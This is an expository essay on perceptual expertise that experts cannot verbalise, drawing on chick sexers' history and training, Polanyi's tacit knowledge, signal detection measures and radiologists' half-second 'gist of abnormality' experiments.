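# Perceptual expertise that experts cannot put into words: chick sexing, radiologists' first impressions and Greeble training

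## What it means to recognise something without being able to say how

Perceptual expertise is the ability, built up through practice, to tell apart things that look the same to most people. Some people who have it cannot explain how they do it. One chick sexer, whose job was to sort newly hatched chicks by sex, remembered a colleague saying of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (a story that The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* takes from a paper by Richard Horsey). A radiologist who sees a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breasts, for half a second can judge better than chance whether it is abnormal, but does no better than chance when asked to click on the abnormality, according to the summary of work by Evans and colleagues in *Finding cancer in mammograms*.

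These two experts are stuck in different ways. The sexer has no description to offer, and the radiologist cannot find the place.

Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, uses "category" to mean a way of behaving differently towards different kinds of thing. We eat some things and not others, flee from some, and describe some. A category in this sense needs no name or rule. A cue is a property of the thing seen that carries information about its category, whether or not the viewer can name that property. The redness of a strawberry is a cue to ripeness even for a child who has never wondered how she chooses which ones to pick.

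Pérez-Gay and Harnad write in *Why Categorical Perception?* that learning a category means detecting which features go along with membership. They trained people to sort visual textures by trial and error with corrective feedback, and made the task harder by reducing the proportion of features that went along with the category. Training is feedback-only when the learner sees an example, guesses its category and is then told the right answer, but not which features to look for.

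### Four ways of being unable to say

"I can't say how I do it" covers four different situations that are easily confused. The expert may be unable to name the cue, or unable to point to where it is. The expert may sincerely give an account that does not describe what guided the judgement. Or the account may be true but not improve the listener's skill.

Faces are the usual example of something people recognise by cues they cannot name. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher whose work is the starting point for most later discussion, observed that any description of an acquaintance will usually fit millions of other people, though we could tell him from all of them at a glance. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, recounts that British police worked around this with a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness picked the nearest matches. Even then,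 the composite picture was only one clue among others. Voices are similar. You can recognise your sister from the word "hello" on a bad phone line, but if someone asks what is distinctive about it, you end up saying something like "it's sort of bright", which is also true of many other people's voices.

A separate difficulty is noticing a change without being able to tell what changed. You may see that a friend looks different, for example, but not know whether it is her hair or her glasses. Howe and Webb (2014) tested this in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*. Ten people saw two photographs of the same woman, each for a second and a half, with a blank second in between. They said whether anything had changed and, if so, which of nine listed features it was (hat, lipstick, necklace and the like). Out of 100 trials with a real change, they noticed 73 on average and picked the right feature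 in 60, leaving 13 in which they knew that something had changed but not what.

Some of those 13 were lucky guesses. Howe and Webb included 40 trials without any change to measure how readily each person said "yes" anyway, and calculated that guessing could account for 8.7 of the 13. The remainder, about four trials in a hundred, is small but statistically reliable. A shortage of words cannot explain it, because the nine options were on the screen.

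Howe and Webb found a much larger effect with thirty red and green disks, three of which switched colour in the same direction. People noticed the change in about 89 trials out of 100, and in 24.5 of those they could not click on a single disk that had changed, against 3.2 expected from guessing. When the changes did not alter the overall balance of red and green, the excess fell to a level that chance could explain, so the viewers were probably relying on a property of the whole display. Howe and Webb acknowledge that such a viewer may well be able to report that there is more red than before, even though she cannot point to a disk that changed. They also caution that she may have known the rough area of the change, which they did not measure. People can also locate a cue without being able to describe it, as when you can point to the corner of your brother's mouth but have no word for what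 it does.

A mistaken account of how someone recognises something is harder to spot than a missing one, because it can sound correct. Suppose a man says he knows his uncle's voice by the accent. If he hears a stranger with the same accent and isn't fooled, the accent is at most part of what he goes by. His explanation alone wouldn't have revealed this. To find out, you have to vary the cues and see whether his judgement changes.

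Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, allows that a cyclist may have "an entirely wrong" idea of how he keeps his balance and still cycle happily. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables. In Polanyi's 1966 paper they cannot say which syllables preceded the shocks, but in his 1962 paper they identify them wrongly. The difference matters more than he suggests, because a wrong answer, unlike no answer, sends other people to look in the wrong place. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the finding in 1956 but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960.

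An explanation of a skill can be true without helping anyone learn it. To recover from a lean of angle α at speed v, a cyclist should steer into the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, so the curve is wider at higher speed and tighter for a bigger lean. Polanyi gives this formula to argue that no one can learn to balance by studying it. He also gives an example from vision. People who put on spectacles that swap left and right are helpless for days, although they know that they only have to swap everything back. Medical students who have learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but have not yet seen patients are in a milder version of the same position.

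Training can also begin when no one can explain the skill. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that when centres for training aircraft spotters opened in 1940, the expert spotters did not know how they had acquired their skill or how to teach it. The centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error.

### Not yet stated, or unstatable

If no expert has yet put into words how they recognise something, that is only weak evidence that nobody could. No number of past failures would prove that nobody could, because the claim also covers every future attempt, and a single good description would refute it.

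Polanyi granted in the 1962 paper that motion studies can pick out some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, although a swimmer could already perform those acts before anyone studied them and could not have said what they were. The shock syllables are similar, because anybody can see them once someone has identified them. He kept a stronger sense of "unspecifiable" for cases like an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. Yet even here, only the people making the twitch were unable to say what it was. The experimenters could identify it because they had recorded the muscle's electrical activity and amplified it a million times.

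Whether people can say how they recognise something also depends on what counts as saying. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi raises the police picture file as a possible objection to his own view, since we may be able to communicate a face "provided we are given adequate means for expressing ourselves" (quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*). Such means include pictures and pointing as well as sentences. The philosopher Tim Thornton asks us to imagine someone who recognises a raincoat but lacks the vocabulary of tailoring. She cannot describe in general terms what is special about the sleeve, but with the coat in front of her she can say that it is how it looks *here*, the way sleeve, shoulder and colour go together. In *Tacit knowledge* (2020), Thornton argues that this is what makes knowledge tacit. It can be expressed, but only through a practical demonstration in context,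 because words alone do not convey it when the coat is absent.

The sociologist Harry Collins draws the line elsewhere. On Thornton's reading, Collins counts a pattern as explicit once someone can transform, mechanise or explain it, whether or not the skilled person could ever describe it. A sieve, for example, sorts stones better than a human does, and there is nothing mysterious about how it does so. Thornton objects that this describes the task and leaves out what the skilled person knows. He seems right, but for sorting skills it is worth asking both which cue separates the categories and what the expert knows about that cue, and the answers can differ.

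### Polanyi's tacit knowledge

At the start of *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi writes that "we can know more than we can tell". He calls what we know but cannot tell tacit knowledge, and he explains why we cannot tell it by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When someone points at a bird, you look at the bird and notice the finger only as a way of finding it. Polanyi calls your awareness of the finger subsidiary and your awareness of the bird focal. He thinks recognition works the same way. We attend *from* the features *to* the face, so we never focus on the features and cannot report them. If we do focus on them, they stop helping us recognise the face, much as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play.

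Thornton doubts that every act of recognition rests on noticing something else. Recognising a colour, for example, does not seem to. And the person with the raincoat may be looking straight at the features that make the difference but lack words for them.

Polanyi's examples fall under several of the four failures. Someone who recognises a familiar face uses cues they cannot name. The cyclist with the wrong theory gives a mistaken account, and the balancing formula is a true account that does not teach the skill. The shock syllables belong with the face or with the mistaken cyclist, depending on which paper you follow. None of these people is like the radiologist, who knows that something is there but cannot find it. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to think that all the problems to which he applied his theory share one pattern, and the differences among these examples give that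 argument some support.

Confusing these failures also weakens one of Polanyi's own arguments, about surgeons. He imagines that all human bodies are identical and that a student has a map of one made from a thousand thin slices. The slices would fully determine where every organ lies, he says, but the student would still not know the arrangement as a surgeon does. He concludes that the surgeon's knowledge is ineffable. Thornton rightly finds this surprising. The slices, with a note on how they fit together, would state the whole arrangement. Polanyi's example therefore shows that a true account can fail to give someone the skill, but not that the surgeon knows something no account could contain.

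### Measuring the skill: d' and AUC

All of this assumes that the person really can sort the things in question. The standard way to check is signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The theory assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of some strength, such as how abnormal it looks. Abnormal images give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap. The viewer answers "abnormal" whenever the impression passes a certain level, called the criterion. That answer is a hit if the image is abnormal and a false alarm if it is normal.

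Take 100 abnormal and 100 normal images, and a viewer who scores 69 hits and 31 false alarms. The measure d' (d-prime) is the distance between the average impression from abnormal images and the average impression from normal ones, in standard deviations. The formula, which the University of Birmingham gives in this form, is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 0.69 sits half a standard deviation above the middle (the table lookup in Woodruff, in *Signal Detection Theory (SDT)*, has the same half) and 0.31 sits half a standard deviation below it. So d' = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A viewer who cannot tell the two kinds of image apart has a d' of 0.

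Reporting only that this viewer got 138 of 200 right, or 69%, is not enough, because that figure changes with the viewer's willingness to say "abnormal", even if their ability to tell abnormal from normal stays the same. The first three rows below show one viewer using three different criteria, and the last row shows a worse viewer.

| Viewer | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Percent correct | d' |
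|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69 | 31 | 69 | about 1 |
| Same viewer, very cautious | 16 | 2 | 57 | about 1 |
| Same viewer, very ready to say "abnormal" | 98 | 84 | 57 | about 1 |
| Less sensitive viewer, balanced | 60 | 40 | 60 | about 0.5 |

A less sensitive viewer gets a higher percentage correct than a more sensitive one whenever the more sensitive viewer is very cautious or very ready to say yes. In 1949 Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this puzzling disagreement arose partly because the radiologists used different criteria, as Stanislaw and Todorov recount.

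Percent correct is also misleading when one category is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 are abnormal, someone who answers "normal" every time without looking is 99% correct, while the balanced viewer, who has some ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones, is 69% correct.

The other common measure is AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher abnormality rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 100 images of each kind, there are 10,000 possible pairs. Our viewer, with a d' of 1, would rate the abnormal image higher in roughly 7,600 of them, an AUC of about 0.76.

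That conversion from d' to AUC assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful, and that d' shifts with the criterion when the widths differ. Experimenters can detect this problem from ratings on a scale but not from yes-or-no answers, which is a good reason to ask how abnormal each image looks.

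## Chick sexers: work records, interviews and a one-minute lesson

Hatcheries that supply egg farms pay people to separate male chicks from female ones soon after they hatch, and they record the sexers' mistakes. There are therefore some figures for how accurate chick sexers are, which is not true of most people who recognise things without being able to say how.

Egg farmers have no use for male chicks. When farmers had to buy chicks unsorted, the cockerels crowded the pullets (young hens), ate a lot of food and sold at a loss, according to Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934). Waiting to sort them was also expensive, because a cockerel's comb takes about a month to appear. Males of today's laying breeds grow too slowly to sell for meat, so hatcheries usually kill them within hours of hatching. *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare* (Spasowska,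 Ahsan and Batkowska, 2026) cites an estimate of 6 to 7 billion killed a year. Germany and France have banned the killing, and some European hatcheries now determine a chick's sex before it hatches. But across the major markets, layer hatcheries still rely mainly on vent sexing, in which someone opens the vent under the chick's tail and looks inside.

### How the method spread from Japan

In 1924, Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono worked out vent sexing at an experiment station in Chiba, Japan. They found that male chicks have a slight bump at the vent that females lack. According to Nishio (2019), a poultry farmer named Manabu Kojima came to the station to learn the technique, but when he tried it on his own birds, he found that many of the females had questionable bumps too. He examined 20,000 chicks and wrote a guide to the different forms and colours of the bump, so the cue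 was described in writing almost as soon as it was found. His work encouraged Masui and others to refine the method.

Japanese sexers formed their first association in 1929 and began to hold competitions. Early competitors took 13 minutes to sex 100 chicks and still made mistakes, while a professional today can do it in just over three.

In 1933 a Japanese delegate demonstrated the method at the World's Poultry Congress in Rome. In *Poultry Keeping*, a newspaper columnist writing as Orpington explained that the delegate had looked for a tiny white point that only males have. The same year a sexer named Yogo went to the United States. The newspaper item *Easy to Discover Baby Chicks' Sex* reports that he sexed 100 chicks in six and a half minutes at a convention in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and that sceptical poultry experts then cut the chicks open and found no errors. By the end of 1934 there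 were schools for sexers in Washington state and in Petaluma, California. S. John Nitta, who had learned in a Japanese hatchery, later set up more schools, and by 1950 nine in ten American sexers were Japanese Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017).

Some Western farmers thought the skill was a gift. A correspondent asked Fred Beeson, who wrote about poultry in Canada, whether it was true that only a few Japanese with an "extra sense" could do it. Beeson (1934) answered in *Chick Sexing* that there was "no mystery to it" and that ordinary people could learn it with practice.

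### What the hand and the eye do

The sexer picks up a chick in the left hand, squeezes out its droppings, and uses both thumbs and the right forefinger to turn the vent inside out. This exposes the genital eminence, a bump about the size of a pinhead that sexers call the bead. Japanese teachers told their students to "learn to see with your fingers". Forsyth (1934), in *Learning to Sex Chicks*, warned beginners that they would not see the bead if they turned the vent out too little, and that the intestine would slide out and cover everything if they turned it too far.

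Embryos of both sexes have a bead. In females it starts to shrink after the twelfth day of incubation, but by Beeson's figures about 40% of females still have a perceptible bump when they hatch. If every male has one, a beginner who can see the bead and follows the obvious rule that a bead means a male would get all the males and 60% of the females right, or 80% overall. Beeson reached about 80% after two weeks of occasional practice. He thought this level was easy to reach because about 80 chicks in 100 are of relatively easy types.

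Getting further takes finer cues, and at least one working sexer could explain them. In 1974 Lyle Scheline, who had been sexing chicks for 22 years, taught them to a writer for Mother Earth News. The male's bulb is glossy and keeps its shape once exposed. The female's bulb, even when large, is duller, gives way when touched and fades within seconds. If Scheline was unsure of a chick, he put it back in the box to check again later.

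People can learn much of chick sexing quickly. After Forsyth taught fifteen Ontario hatcherymen for four days, six were 90 to 95% accurate and the others were at least 80% accurate. Forsyth was reporting on his own class, and he does not mention how fast they worked or who checked their accuracy. Still, he admits he had doubted the training would work at all.

### What sexers say

Horsey quotes the remark "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" from a web page by R. D. Martin, an Australian sexer, who was quoting a former colleague. Martin argued that intuition plays a part in many decisions when sexers work at 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour.

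The "nothing" is presumably a missing bead. If so, the colleague knew what a sexer normally looks for but could not explain how he judged a chick without it. We also can't tell whether the chick really was a cockerel, because the passage that Horsey quotes stops before that.

Martin could say what sexers look for, and he wrote a book about the technique. According to the summary in Burke's Backyard's *Chicken Sexing*, sexers look for a degenerate penis, which all males and 15% of females have, and the skill lies in identifying those females. Horsey says more generally that sexers "in many cases" have no idea how they decide. This is probably true of the chicks that are hard to sex, but the only testimony Horsey offers for it is Martin's.

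In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) reported more systematic interviews with five professional sexers. The five had worked full-time for 24 years on average, and four had retired from the same Californian company. They estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy. They put their best accuracy at 99.4% and their top speed at 960 chicks an hour. Reaching their best had taken two to six years, at about a million chicks a year, and several said it took that long to learn all the "types" of bead.

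Nobody seems to agree on how many types there are. Beeson lists six for males and four for females, and Mississippi State University Extension gives over fifteen in all. One of the five sexers said 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand.

All five sexers had trained on live chicks, which experts then checked. None remembered any simple diagrams, and none had seen pictures of chick genitalia, including one who had been to a special school. Most thought the hardest part was "reading the bead" or learning the types, and only one mentioned the handling. They told Biederman and Shiffrar that they looked for the bead but also matched types. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". They could listen to music while they worked, but four of the five could not talk or think about anything else while sexing a chick.

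Pay helps explain why they spent years on rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. On those terms, a sexer needed just over 97% accuracy to break even. At 95%, she would earn 95 cents on every hundred chicks and owe $1.75 for her mistakes.

Biederman and Shiffrar report figures that the sexers recalled from memory, which they trusted because hatcheries kept careful records for pay. Such records can also mislead, because some sexers hid possible mistakes by calling doubtful chicks male. Suppose that a sexer is certain, and right, about 900 chicks in a box of 1,000, and that the other 100 are half male and half female. If she puts all 100 with the males, she misjudges 50 pullets and is 95% accurate, but the tray of pullets contains no males, so a farmer who buys it will never find out about the 50 mistakes. According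 to the newspaper item *Telling Sex of Chicks*, British breeders in the 1930s sold pullets with a guarantee of 95 to 97% accuracy. A sexer could meet such a guarantee partly by calling more of the doubtful chicks male.

Dissection doesn't always settle a chick's sex either. NICT's *令和5年度研究開発成果概要図*, a project summary from a Japanese research agency, describes how researchers in Japan first dissected chicks to determine each one's sex reliably. The sex glands of some newly hatched chicks were too immature to judge, so the researchers switched to a genetic test. This is a reason not to read too much into the difference between 98% and 99.4%, though it doesn't suggest that professional sexers are bad at their job.

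### The one-minute lesson

Biederman had first come across the problem in a textbook by the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, which reprinted photographs of chick genitalia that T. H. Canfield published in 1941. He studied the photographs on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how males differed from females. Other psychologists he asked had failed too, except for one who claimed to have succeeded.

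He learned of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, from a newspaper profile. Carlson let the two psychologists watch him work. He looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb. They then gave him a copy of Canfield's photographs and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male bead was convex (bulging outwards) and the female bead was flat or concave. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

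So Carlson could point to the place, and the psychologists described in general terms what was there. Even their description was not entirely new, because some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy".

Biederman and Shiffrar think that convexity works well as a cue because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas how long or how sharply curved something looks depends on the viewpoint. They call properties like convexity "nonaccidental", and say that people judge them quickly and well but are slow and inaccurate with lengths and degrees of curvature.

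To test the cue, they used 18 of Canfield's photographs, nine of each sex. Canfield had chosen them to show rare and difficult types. Types a and b made up 64% of the males in his sample of 10,000 chicks but appeared in only two of the nine male pictures. Types d and d' made up 0.58% of the males and also appeared in two.

The novices were students and staff at two universities. They first sorted the pictures by intuition, without feedback. Those at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions. They were to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or just above. In a male, the structure there would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. In a female, it would look pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flattish. The sheet included sketches of both and a note that the male structure was usually larger.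 These novices then sorted the same pictures again in a different order. The novices at Buffalo did the second round without instructions.

| Group | Correct, all 18 pictures | Correct, weighted by how common each type is | Correlation with professionals, picture by picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices before the lesson | 60.5% | 65.3% | .21 |
| Novices after the lesson | 84% | 89.8% | .82 |
| Uninstructed novices, first round | 59.0% | not given | not given |
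| Uninstructed novices, second round | 54.1% | not given | not given |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% | .57 (between two random halves of the group) |

The last column compares which pictures people got wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean that novices and professionals found exactly the same pictures hard, and 0 would mean no relation. After a minute's reading, the novices' mistakes were more like the professionals' (.82) than like the novices' own from the first round (.63).

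The novices were somewhat better than chance before reading anything. Biederman and Shiffrar think the novices took a prominent bead to mean a male, which is often right.

Biederman and Shiffrar describe 36 novices split into two halves, but they report results for 16 uninstructed novices, not 18. They also give the novices' starting score as 60.5% in one place and 62% in another. Both scores could be right if 62% was the score of the Santa Cruz novices and 60.5% was the average of the two groups. The lesson would then have added 22 points instead of 23.5, which makes little difference.

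### How much the lesson proves

The experiment shows that someone can state a useful cue for a chick's sex in a few sentences, and that novices can use it straight away. This matters because many people had studied Canfield's photographs without success. But the result is weaker than the jump from 60.5% to 84% suggests, for several reasons.

Biederman and Shiffrar tested their rule on the same 18 photographs they had studied to find it. This is the main problem, and they do not discuss it. A rule drawn from 18 pictures will tend to work on those pictures. A fresh set would have shown how well it works on chicks in general, but they knew of no other pictures of the variations. Repeating the set also let the novices use whatever they remembered from the first round. The uninstructed group did not improve on a second look, which is some evidence that memory alone did not raise scores, but that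 group came from a different university and may have differed in other ways.

It is also hard to tell which part of the lesson helped the novices, because they were told together where to look, what shape to look for and that males are usually larger. A group told only where to look would have been a very useful comparison, because Biederman's twenty years of failure suggest that finding the place may be most of the difficulty.

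The professionals did worse on the photographs than people with a minute's training, but this does not mean the novices had become better sexers. If errors fall evenly on both sexes, 99.4% accuracy on live chicks is a d' of about 5, and 72% on the photographs is a d' of about 1.2. Biederman and Shiffrar attribute about half of the drop in accuracy to the unusual share of rare types, and guess that the use of photographs accounts for the rest. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze and release the bead and watch it change. Their guess fits what Scheline taught, since a still photograph can't show whether a bump keeps its shape or fades. Some of the pictures were also misleading. In female c', the bead points at the camera and looks convex, and all five professionals called it male.

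That shared mistake is some of the best evidence that professionals use the shape of the bead. If they judge by convexity, a female whose bead looks convex should fool them, and this one did. The correlation of .82 also supports this, though with only 18 pictures the true value could be anywhere from about .57 to .93. The professionals may instead have been matching whole types, and mistaken c' for a male because it resembled a male type.

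Biederman and Shiffrar themselves think that sexers need more than one rule. They suggest that when the bead's shape is unclear, a sexer recognises the particular type by other contours that matter only for that type. This would explain the years of extra learning, because some types are rare. Among 1,000 practice chicks, about 500 would be male, and only three of those would be of types d and d'. The two researchers propose an album of rare types, so that learners could compare them side by side without waiting for them to hatch.

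A rule may also need adjusting from breed to breed. Kumamoto Prefecture's *初生雛の肛門鑑別は、鶏種専用の AIモデルを活用することで、動画での雌雄判定が可能* (2025) describes image classifiers trained on tens of thousands of pictures of chicks' vents. On video of Amakusa Daio chicks, a classifier trained on that breed got 96.5% of the males and 89.5% of the females right, leaving out chicks that it could not classify. A classifier trained on another breed got only 84.6% of the males and 63.3% of the females right on the same task. The two breeds have quite different origins, so this may be an extreme case, and the classifiers may not use the cues that people use. Still, this is another reason to test the one-minute lesson on different birds.

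Biederman and Shiffrar end with an example of seven tanks shown in profile, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact, which most readers cannot sort. They then give a rule that lets anyone sort all seven: if the rear of the turret is completely curved, without notches, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. The example shows why telling people where to look is so effective, but it has the same limitation as the chick pictures, because the rule might fail on an eighth tank. They add that an experienced observer may come to recognise a Leopard by the grill at its back, which is faster than checking the turret, and conjecture that sexers do something similar with familiar types of bead.

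### Did anyone teach sexers the cues?

Horsey says, without giving a source, that sexers teach their skill explicitly, by showing and discussing rare or confusing examples and pointing out the cues. Biederman and Shiffrar's sexers remembered no such teaching, only sorting live chicks and having experts check the results. The disagreement matters because people often say that sexers learn from feedback alone, and the second account sounds like that.

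The early teaching material supports him. Learners in Canada in 1934 had a textbook, *Sexing Baby Chicks*, with photographs and descriptions of the types. Beeson tells his readers to practise opening the vent first, then look only for obvious males for several days, and then compare what they see with the book's descriptions and pictures. He thought that learning without the book would be as unreasonable as learning without chicks. Two young men from British Columbia who had reached 80 to 90% accuracy wrote to him that a student without the book would find it extremely difficult to classify the formations. Their letter is an endorsement, but it shows that they used the book. According to Spasowska and colleagues, anatomical description still guides professional training today.

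The five Californians may have been right about their own training. They were recalling lessons from decades earlier, and most had worked for one company, which may have had its own way of teaching. Biederman and Shiffrar also asked about simple diagrams and pictures, but a teacher can explain a good deal without either. A trainer can point out the cue by holding up a chick and saying "look at the bead, see how round it is." The sexers had certainly learned the word "bead" from someone, and they knew where the bead was.

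So the common story that sexers learn from feedback alone is wrong about at least some of them and unproven for the rest. It is still unclear how much the explanations helped, because none of these accounts compares learners who had the textbook with learners who did not. Everyone agrees that nobody became good without handling a great many chicks.

In Horsey's theory, both explanations and practice help people learn to sex chicks. He thinks that people pick up cues unconsciously, but only from things they are attending to, and he cites experiments by Jiang and Chun in which people learned regularities implicitly only when they attended to the relevant information. He suggests that we automatically attend to the right place when we look at faces and animals, but that someone has to direct our attention when we look at chicks. The sexer then learns the cues through practice, and may end up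 using some that nobody ever mentioned. Biederman and Shiffrar's results are compatible with this theory, but their experiment covered only the first minute of training.

### The philosophers' chick sexer

Philosophers use the chick sexer in a dispute about what knowledge requires. Reliabilists hold that a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. Their opponents think the believer must also be able to offer some justification. A sexer who is nearly always right but has no idea why looks like a test case.

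Robert Brandom discusses the chick sexer in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998). He accepts that she can know that a chick is male. Other people who know her record can rely on her word, even though she can't defend it. But he thinks she has to be an exception, and that reliability could not replace reasons everywhere. If nobody ever gave or asked for reasons, people would only be responding to chicks, as a parrot might respond to red things by squawking "red", and their responses would not be beliefs.

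Brandom also argues that a theory based on objective probabilities cannot give a stable answer to whether a belief is knowledge, because how reliable someone is depends on which cases you count. Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals show how this could happen, since they never missed the most common types but all missed c'. Suppose that one of them gets an odd-looking chick right. She is very reliable about chicks in general but may be quite unreliable about chicks like this one, so it is unclear whether she knew. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that the problem does not undermine an account on which such knowledge consists in tracking the truth, where tracking is defined by conditional probabilities. For a sexer, these would presumably be her hit rate (the chance that she says "male" if the chick is male) and her false-alarm rate (the chance that she says "male"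 if the chick is female). But those rates also vary from type to type, so the odd chick may still be a problem.

John McDowell objects to Brandom's account of observation. He holds that seeing that something is so gives you a reason of your own, which a reliable response alone would not. Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, divides McDowell's objections into semantic and epistemic ones and concludes that the epistemic ones face serious difficulty.

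Unlike the sexer in these arguments, real sexers know which part of the chick to look at and can say something about its shape. They also know how accurate they are, because their pay depended on it. Biederman and Shiffrar's sexers showed doubtful chicks to colleagues and cut the chick open if the colleagues disagreed. When a tray seemed to have too many males, they resisted the urge to call the remaining hard cases female. Asked for her reasons, such a sexer might say that the bead was round, or at worst that she is right 99 times in 100, which is a good reason even for a chick with no visible bead. Brandom's argument still holds, since it only requires that a sexer without reasons be possible, but philosophers shouldn't cite the trade as proof that such people exist.

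The professionals got every one of the most common types right from the photographs, which have no smell. This counts against a story Brandom also passes on, as hearsay, that sexers believe they go by sight while research has shown that they go by smell.

Horsey sees nothing peculiar about sexers. We all recognise chairs and tigers quickly and reliably, he says, and we have no access to how we do it. He also thinks that such recognition works by separate features even when it feels like taking in the whole, and his best evidence comes from reading. In experiments by Van Orden, people saw a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then a word. When the word was "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. This mistake suggests that fluent readers turn letters into sounds before they recognise a word, even though they feel that they recognise it by its look.

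The reading experiments show that people can be wrong about how they recognise something. They don't show that sexers use separate features, because a written word, unlike a chick's vent, is already divided into letters. The misleading photograph of c' is better evidence that they do. Horsey also exaggerates when he calls everyday recognition "completely inaccessible to introspection", since most people can say that a tiger has stripes. But he is right that the sexer is no more mysterious than the rest of us, and may be less so, since sexers have had a textbook with photographs since the 1930s.

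## Half-second viewing experiments with radiologists

Since 1975, researchers have shown radiologists X-ray images too briefly for them to look at any particular part, and the radiologists have still done better than chance at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Chick sexers, by contrast, know which part of the chick to look at.

In a 1975 experiment, Harold Kundel, a radiologist, and Calvin Nodine, a psychologist, showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* that the radiologists' d', a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, was 1.0, and that it rose to 2.5 when they could look for as long as they liked. A radiologist who is equally ready to say "normal" and "abnormal" would get about 69 films in 100 right with a d' of 1.0 and about 89 with a d' of 2.5.

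Kundel and Nodine thought that reading an X-ray begins with a response to the whole film. The radiologist notices large differences from a normal film, then moves her eyes to check them. On this account, the first glance is useful because it shows her where to look next.

The psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues have argued for another kind of first impression, which they call the gist of abnormality. It is the impression, formed from the whole image in a fraction of a second, that a medical image is abnormal, without any indication of where the abnormality is. Ordinary scenes can give a similar impression. Raat and colleagues point out that someone who glimpses a photograph may be quite sure that it contained an animal, but not sure which animal or where it was.

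### One trial, step by step

Most of the later experiments follow much the same procedure. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) describes one version. A cross appears in the middle of the screen for half a second to draw the radiologist's gaze there. A mammogram then replaces the cross for half a second. Next, a mask, which is a plain white shape with the outline of the breast, appears for another half-second and cuts off further visual processing of the image. Finally, the radiologist moves a slider to rate the image from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal). She has no time limit for the rating and isn't told whether she was right.

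Some experiments also test localisation by showing the radiologist an empty outline of the breast and asking her to click where she thinks the abnormality was. Brennan and colleagues left this step out.

Researchers usually calculate d' by counting ratings above 50 as "abnormal" and ratings below 50 as "normal". The AUC uses the whole scale and is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one.

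### Radiologists and cytologists in 2013

In 2013 Karla Evans and her colleagues tested 55 radiologists on mammograms and 38 cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, on images of cervical smears. Half of the images were abnormal, and each image appeared for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The researchers chose subtle abnormalities, and some of the mammograms came from women whose cancer had been missed by radiologists a year or two earlier, although it was visible in hindsight.

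The radiologists had a d' of about 1 and the cytologists about 1.2. Both groups did better than chance even when they saw an image for only a quarter of a second, which is too short to look deliberately at one breast and then the other. Sixty people without medical training did the same tasks after a short tutorial, half with mammograms and half with smears. Their d' was about 0.25, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

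The radiologists' AUCs ranged from 0.64 at a quarter of a second to 0.72 at two seconds, below the 0.76 or so expected from a d' of 1. That expected value depends on the assumption of equal bell curves, which radiologists' impressions don't seem to fit. In *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) found that ratings tended to cluster around two values instead of one, and Raat and colleagues found that their own radiologists' results did not have the shape that bell curves would produce. AUC does not depend on this assumption, so it is the safer measure here. By this measure, a radiologist shown one abnormal and one normal mammogram would rate the abnormal one higher about two times in three.

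All the cytologists and 15 of the radiologists also had to click on the abnormality. A click counted as correct only if it fell inside a boundary an expert had drawn around the abnormal area. The radiologists clicked in the right place on 15% of the images they had correctly rated as abnormal, and the cytologists on 16%, about the same as random clicking would achieve.

The radiologists were no better at clicking on the right place when they were more confident that the image was abnormal. If they had just been lucky on some trials and happened to be looking straight at the lump, they should have been more confident and clicked more accurately on those trials.

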